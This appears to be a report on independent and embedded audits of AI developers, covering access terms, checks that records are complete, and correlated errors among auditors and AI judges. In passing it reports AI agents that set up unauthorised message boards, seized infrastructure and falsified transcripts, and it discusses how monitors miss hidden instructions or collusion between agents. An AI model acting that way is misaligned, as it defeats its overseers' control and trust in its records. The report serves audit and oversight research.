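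Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has argued for this trade. In a post listed on its blog on 29 September 2026, it argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which had arisen much earlier in development. Elsewhere, it proposes "training-run assessments", in which an outsider examines intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. It would be hard for a developer to send all this material to an outside office, or for a visitor with a two-day pass to read it.

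OpenAI has asked outside experts to review its work instead of repeating it when repeating it was not realistic. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for such experiments, so the outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

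That review shows outsiders can improve evidence they did not produce. But reviewers who see only the experiments the company chose to share cannot tell whether the unshared experiments gave worse results. An embedded evaluator with access to the training systems might be able to find out.

### Principles, promises and signed terms

The proposals and agreements differ most on how much the company may decide. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. The contracts treated as confidential both their own terms and everything a tester learned by using an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its review to those grounds.

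OpenAI published new principles in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cover four areas of testing and give the company time to fix problems before publication. *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, lists the areas as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

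Delaying publication of a weakness until it is fixed is reasonable when publishing it sooner would help attackers. Readers should still learn afterwards that the weakness existed and how long it took to fix.

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first of these evaluators is Accenture. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

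Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI of November 2026 allows a closer comparison between a proposal and what an evaluator actually got.

| | Apollo Research's proposals | OpenAI's principles (2026) | Anthropic's commitment | Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Equivalent to an employee's, deep and persistent | Proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual property limits | Comparable to an employee's | Agreed models and periods, for four months |
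| **Scope** | The claims that a developer's safety case must make | Requests that are clearly defined and agreed | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Four agreed claims |
| **Staff** | Not specified in its summaries | Not specified in press reports | Evaluators may speak to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo Research may suggest others |
| **Publication** | Public reports | Responsible publication, after time for repairs | Not settled | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |

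Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information could be unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a similar limit on redactions. Apollo Research may also explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, although an evaluator who cannot see a withheld file may struggle to tell why the company withheld it.

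The four claims are that training did not encourage "subversion" (a model covertly working against its developers), that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research can examine the second claim largely for itself by running tests. The third depends much more on OpenAI's records, since a single missing transcript could contain an attempt that would disprove the claim.

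METR has more freedom within a smaller area. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learned by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities there. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

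Goodfire, which develops ways to see what is happening inside a model, has a different role. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a customer would be wrong to count it as an outside audit. OpenAI nevertheless announced all four organisations under the heading "embedded assessments".

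### What employees can tell an embedded evaluator

Interviews are supposed to reveal what the records leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

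OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The list has some justification, since few employees know what an outsider is allowed to hear. But it also lets the company know who has been talking, which could discourage an employee who remembers the dismissals at OpenAI in October.

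The agreement also bars Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. (The agreement calls this confirmation an "attestation", which is unrelated to hardware attestation.) If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

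Suppose Larkfield accepted an evaluator on these terms, and a Larkfield engineer mentioned over lunch that the team had run the break-in test eleven times. The evaluator could ask Larkfield to confirm this. If Larkfield declined, the evaluator could report the refusal, but could publish the engineer's claim only after finding the other ten runs in the records. The rule protects Larkfield from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also makes an employee's tip of little use to the public unless the evaluator can search a complete set of records.

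### Showing that the records are complete

The evaluator's best approach is to find a second count of the same events, as Brömme's measure of coverage requires. Larkfield's folder of results might contain 40 runs of the break-in test. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, keeps a separate list, which might show 46 jobs that loaded both the model and the test. Coverage would be 40/46, or 87%, and Larkfield would have to explain the other six, which might be crashed jobs or failed tests.

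METR did a check of this kind when it traced 100 messages. The check would be stronger if different people administered the two sets of records, so that no one person could delete entries from both to make them match. Bills from an outside cloud provider would be better still, because Larkfield could not edit them.

The evaluator could combine this check with several others:

| Measure | What it would help to show | What it would miss |
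|---|---|---|
| Compare test results with the scheduler's list or a cloud provider's bills | Whether runs are missing | Runs on computers that neither source covers |
| Record a digest of each transcript in a log with an outside witness as soon as the run ends | Whether anyone changed or deleted the transcript later | Entries that were false when the system first wrote them |
| Let the evaluator write the search and run it on the full database | Whether the company picked convenient examples | Anything the company keeps in another database |
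| Compare digests of the tested model and the model in use, with attestation from both machines | Whether customers get the version that the evaluator tested | Different filters or instructions around the same model |
| Search the training data for the test questions | Whether the model has seen the answers | Reworded questions, or data the company has not disclosed |
| Log every request for access and the company's reply, with signatures from both | How often the company refused | Records that the evaluator did not know to request |

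The second measure would have removed one of METR's doubts. If OpenAI had recorded hourly digests of the message board from the start, in a log that the agents could not reach, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the older messages before 20 July. The log would not have helped with the falsified entries in the transcripts, because it would have preserved them exactly as the agents had made them.

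One remedy for false entries is to collect records where the tested system does not control them. The machine that receives the model's commands can log them, and any difference between that log and the model's account is a reason to investigate. But this works only while the model has no control over that machine, and during the summer OpenAI's agents had gained control of part of the company's infrastructure.

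Searching the training data would have been useful in the FrontierMath case, where only a verbal promise protected most of the problems. Such a search easily finds exact copies but has more trouble with paraphrased problems. An evaluator would also need to confirm that the data it was shown was all the data used in training.

If the evaluator works on the company's premises and signs findings on a Larkfield laptop, Larkfield's administrators may be able to copy the signing key. The evaluator could instead keep the key on a small device that signs documents without releasing the key. Even then, a compromised laptop might display one document and send a different one to be signed, so the evaluator should later check the signed copy on a machine that Larkfield has never administered.

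### Gaps that better records would leave

Some evidence never enters a computer system. A manager can tell a team in person to stop testing a model that keeps failing, and the records will show that the project ended but not why. Only someone who was there can explain, so auditors have a reason to ask for confidential interviews as well as logs.

An audit's scope can also leave gaps. Even perfect records from 26 June to 13 July would not show what happened in May, when, according to OpenAI's staff, its models were already setting up unauthorised message boards. An evaluator who accepts fixed dates can at least ask the company why it chose them and publish the answer, as Wijk and colleagues did. OpenAI told them that a model first gained administrator access to the software in question on 26 June, but they could not confirm this because it was out of scope.

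The public report can make these limits visible. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on evaluating AI, recommends that reports state who the auditors were, what they examined and how, which resources they could use, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. OpenAI also recommends, in its guidance on outside evaluations, that reports specify which claim the test was designed to examine. For an embedded evaluation, it would also help to list what the evaluator requested but did not get. Larkfield could still withhold the ten missing runs, but its customers would know that the evaluator had asked for them.

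Finally, auditors need time to read the records. During the Hugging Face investigation, the AI agents that analysed the transcripts wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators had six days. Longer placements, such as Apollo Research's four months, would give people more time to check such work by hand. But as the records become more complete, evaluators will have to leave a larger share of them to another AI model.

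## Whether separate auditors make separate mistakes

An AI model that helps audit another model may read every record and still miss what the audited model missed. METR's investigators took this risk at OpenAI when they used one of the models involved in the attack to read most of the transcripts. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two checks miss the same fault for the same reason.

Auditors with separate signing keys and separate owners can still make the same mistake. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator service and an outside firm both count any answer that opens with a refusal as a refusal. Both will miss the 100 answers that refuse at first and then give useful help, and customers will take the matching results as confirmation.

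*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that AI makes separate auditors more likely to make the same mistakes. Two organisations can have separate staff, managers and budgets, as the engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires, and still license the same model. Using models from different vendors only partly helps, because vendors train on much of the same public text and code.

The main job of a separate auditing organisation is to stop the audited company from hiding bad results, but many people who want one also expect it to notice different things than the company would. Researchers have tested a similar expectation in software, and the best-known experiment is 40 years old.

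### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and accepting the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

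Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

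Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 each passed more than 99% of the tests. But the failures overlapped far more than chance would explain, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three programs that voted failed on about 40. Voting therefore helped a great deal, but if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only one or two inputs in a million.

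Knight and Leveson's critics, chiefly the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this by experiment. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own. That study, too, found that failures were not independent.

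Many of the faults that caused the shared failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. Two auditors could likewise describe different methods and still miss the same cases, so comparing those descriptions may not reveal the overlap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They requested 69 programs from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

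Most of the faulty programs incorrectly implemented the same two parts of the specification, which concern whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages.

Voting helped here too. On average, single programs failed on 387 inputs and groups of three failed on 131. One program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three members were wrong on each one.

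Both experiments used one small programming problem, so their numbers do not apply to audits. But the experiments do suggest that a second auditor protects well against one auditor's carelessness and less well against a misunderstanding that many competent people share.

### Nine AI judges

Evaluators often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel, hoping the models' mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

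In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority view as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the judges err on exactly the same items.

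Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single judge, and with a simulation in which each judge was as accurate as the real one but made errors independently of the others.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
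| The same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The last column shows how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine. In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

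Using models from different companies did not stop the judges from making similar errors. The two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

People seem to differ more than machines in the mistakes they make. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes in the main test, although he drew their answers from a pool and did not follow individual people. This supports having people on an audit team, provided they form their own views. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

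Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge could disagree with the majority without being wrong. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. A more serious limit is that the judges did short classification tasks, not audits. The models are also no longer the newest, although Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues that found models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

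### How much a second auditor adds

Suppose two auditors each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two auditors each miss a fault with probability *p* = 10% and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), the probability that both miss it is *p*², or 1%. If the correlation is 0.44, the value Kohli measured when the judges compared AI answers, the probability is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 5%.

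Suppose Larkfield's model gave 1,000 harmful answers and the company's grading program missed 100 of them. A second grader with independent errors would miss about 10 of those 100, but one whose errors had a correlation of 0.44 with the first grader's would miss about 50. The second grader would still be worth having, because it would catch the other half.

The formula for the effective number of reviewers comes from survey sampling:

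*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the actual number of reviewers. The miss rate does not appear in the formula, so with a correlation of 0.44 the results are the same whether each reviewer misses 10% of faults or 30%.

| Reviewers | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 1.99 |
| No limit | 2.27 |

Larkfield could therefore hire a hundred such reviewers and get the equivalent of little more than two. But this formula measures how much extra reviewers steady the average opinion. It does not give the probability that they all miss the same fault, which matters more in a safety audit and is harder to work out.

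### A numerical study with assumed inputs

Ghanem and Al-Bander used the joint-miss formula to compare different kinds of audit. They calculated the chance that an audit would catch and report a fault that an AI agent had already missed. Their model multiplies the auditor's chance of catching the fault by the chance of reporting it. The result is zero if the records could not show the fault.

The four types of fault were a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, a rewritten log, and secret coordination between the audited agent and the auditor's agent. The table shows the worst result across the four types, because somebody trying to deceive the auditor would choose the type that works best. "Different tools" means models from several other vendors combined with fixed, hand-written rules.

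| Audit | Chance of catching the fault | Chance of reporting it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm using the company's model family, with witnessed records | 9.9% | 0.9 | 8.9% |
| Internal team with different tools and attested records | 85.9% | 0.6 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm with different tools and attested records | 85.9% | 0.9 | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor with different tools and attested records | 85.9% | 1.0 | 85.9% |

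On these figures, the internal team does almost six times as well as the outside firm that uses the company's model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the result doesn't establish that tools matter more than ownership. They assumed that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. They also assumed that 90% of those misses have a cause in common with the audited agent when the two share a model family, and 5% when their tools are different. They assumed the reporting chances too. They warn readers not to quote the results as detection rates for any real system.

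The internal team's lead depends on its assumed 0.6 chance of reporting what it finds. Managers would have to suppress about nine in ten findings, lowering that chance to about 0.1, before the team did no better than the outside firm (0.1 × 85.9% is roughly 8.9%).

Other assumptions also affect the comparison. If the fixed rules helped only with the faults they were written to catch, the internal team's result would fall to 30.6%. If only 80% of same-family misses had a common cause, the outside firm's result would rise to about 18%. With both changes, the two audits would do equally well if the chance of reporting were about 0.35. At 0.6, the internal team would still do better, but by much less.

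An outside firm paid by the company also might not report 90% of what it finds. If it were as lenient as the auditors the Gujarat plants hired, it would do even worse in the model.

The comparison also assumes that the outside firm lacks the internal team's tools and records, a handicap it could easily remove. With them, the firm would reach 77.3%. Ownership therefore matters in the model once the tools are equally good. A company that has already hired an outside firm should make sure the firm does not rely on the company's own model family.

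The model leaves out whatever human auditors would find on their own. It also doesn't count false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every transaction would appear perfect.

### Faults that every auditor misses

Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, replicated the study from its published code and raised an objection that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe in a revised version of their paper. They had argued that adding auditors who share components with the audited system could not lower the miss rate below a floor, which represents the faults that all such auditors miss. They put this floor at 4.6% for a panel with Kohli's level of correlation.

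Toeda objects that data on pairs of auditors cannot establish this floor. Two models can give the same probability that one auditor misses a fault and that two auditors both miss it, but different probabilities for larger groups. In one model, no auditor can catch certain faults, while in the other, faults vary in difficulty but all can be caught.

| Number of auditors | All miss the fault, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss the fault, if faults only vary in difficulty |
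|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If the middle column is correct, Larkfield would gain almost nothing from a third auditor with similar tools and should pay for different tools instead. If the right-hand column is correct, additional auditors would keep finding faults, and nine would miss fewer than 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe 4.6% as an upper bound on the floor, not an estimate of it. They still think some floor is likely if, for example, a hidden instruction works on a whole family of models.

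Kohli counted 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, so the count covers errors shared by the whole group, not just by pairs. But it cannot show whether a tenth judge would have got some of those items right, and it provides little evidence about faults in an audit.

### What the public can see

A customer can't judge whether a checker is likely to make the same mistakes as the system it checks without knowing how the two differ, and this information is scarce. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

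A check on an agent's work counted as independent if it was separate from the part that did the work or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically count. Of the 63 documents, four clearly showed this independence, 36 showed it partially, 20 were unclear, two showed that it was absent, and the question did not apply to one. By contrast, 40 clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described records of its actions.

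More than four of the 63 systems in the review may have independent checkers, because companies may have controls that they do not publish. One researcher did the main coding, and no second person tested its consistency. The two researchers also chose documents rich in technical detail instead of drawing a random sample, and many of the papers were written for other purposes. Still, most of these documents contained little that a reader could use to check for shared mistakes.

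Shi and DiFranzo suggest that developers publish who or what does the checking, what evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent used, and what happens when a check fails. For Larkfield, this would mean disclosing that its grading program runs on another version of the model under test. Customers would then have reason to be careful, but they still wouldn't know how many faults the program misses.

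### How to measure shared mistakes

To measure shared mistakes, researchers need to know which faults are really there, so they have to plant some. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose doing this first with AI agents built for benchmarks. An experiment on real audits could work as follows:

1. People who work for neither the developer nor the auditors plant known faults of several types in a copy of a real system and its records. They leave some cases clean, to measure false alarms.
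2. Several auditors examine the copy without communicating. Some use the audited system's model family, some use other vendors' models or fixed rules, and some are people working without AI.
3. Each auditor gives its raw findings to the researchers before the developer sees them, and writes its report afterwards.
4. The researchers count how often each auditor, each pair and each larger group missed a fault, separately for each type of fault.

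Comparing the auditors' raw findings with their reports would give measured reporting chances to replace the assumed 0.6 and 0.9. The comparison would be realistic only if the developer chose and paid some of the auditors in the usual way and the auditors did not know which faults were planted.

Counting misses by larger groups would address Toeda's objection, but the number of planted faults needed depends on the size of the group. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 faults to tell the table's two columns apart with reasonable confidence using three auditors, but only about 150 using nine, because the columns differ much more at that size.

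Planted faults may not resemble the ones an AI system makes by itself. Ghanem therefore suggests comparing an auditor's miss rate on the system's own faults with its miss rate on faults planted independently. If the auditor missed 50% of the system's own faults and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 5. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the auditor's errors are independent of the system's. A high ratio could also mean that the system's own faults are harder for any auditor to find. Researchers could check this by giving the same faults to an auditor that shares no model or tools with the system.

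Planting faults would work as a test for mistakes that happen fairly often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software must almost never fail. An AI audit that had to let through no more than one dangerous fault in a million would present the same difficulty, since researchers would have to plant millions of faults to test it.
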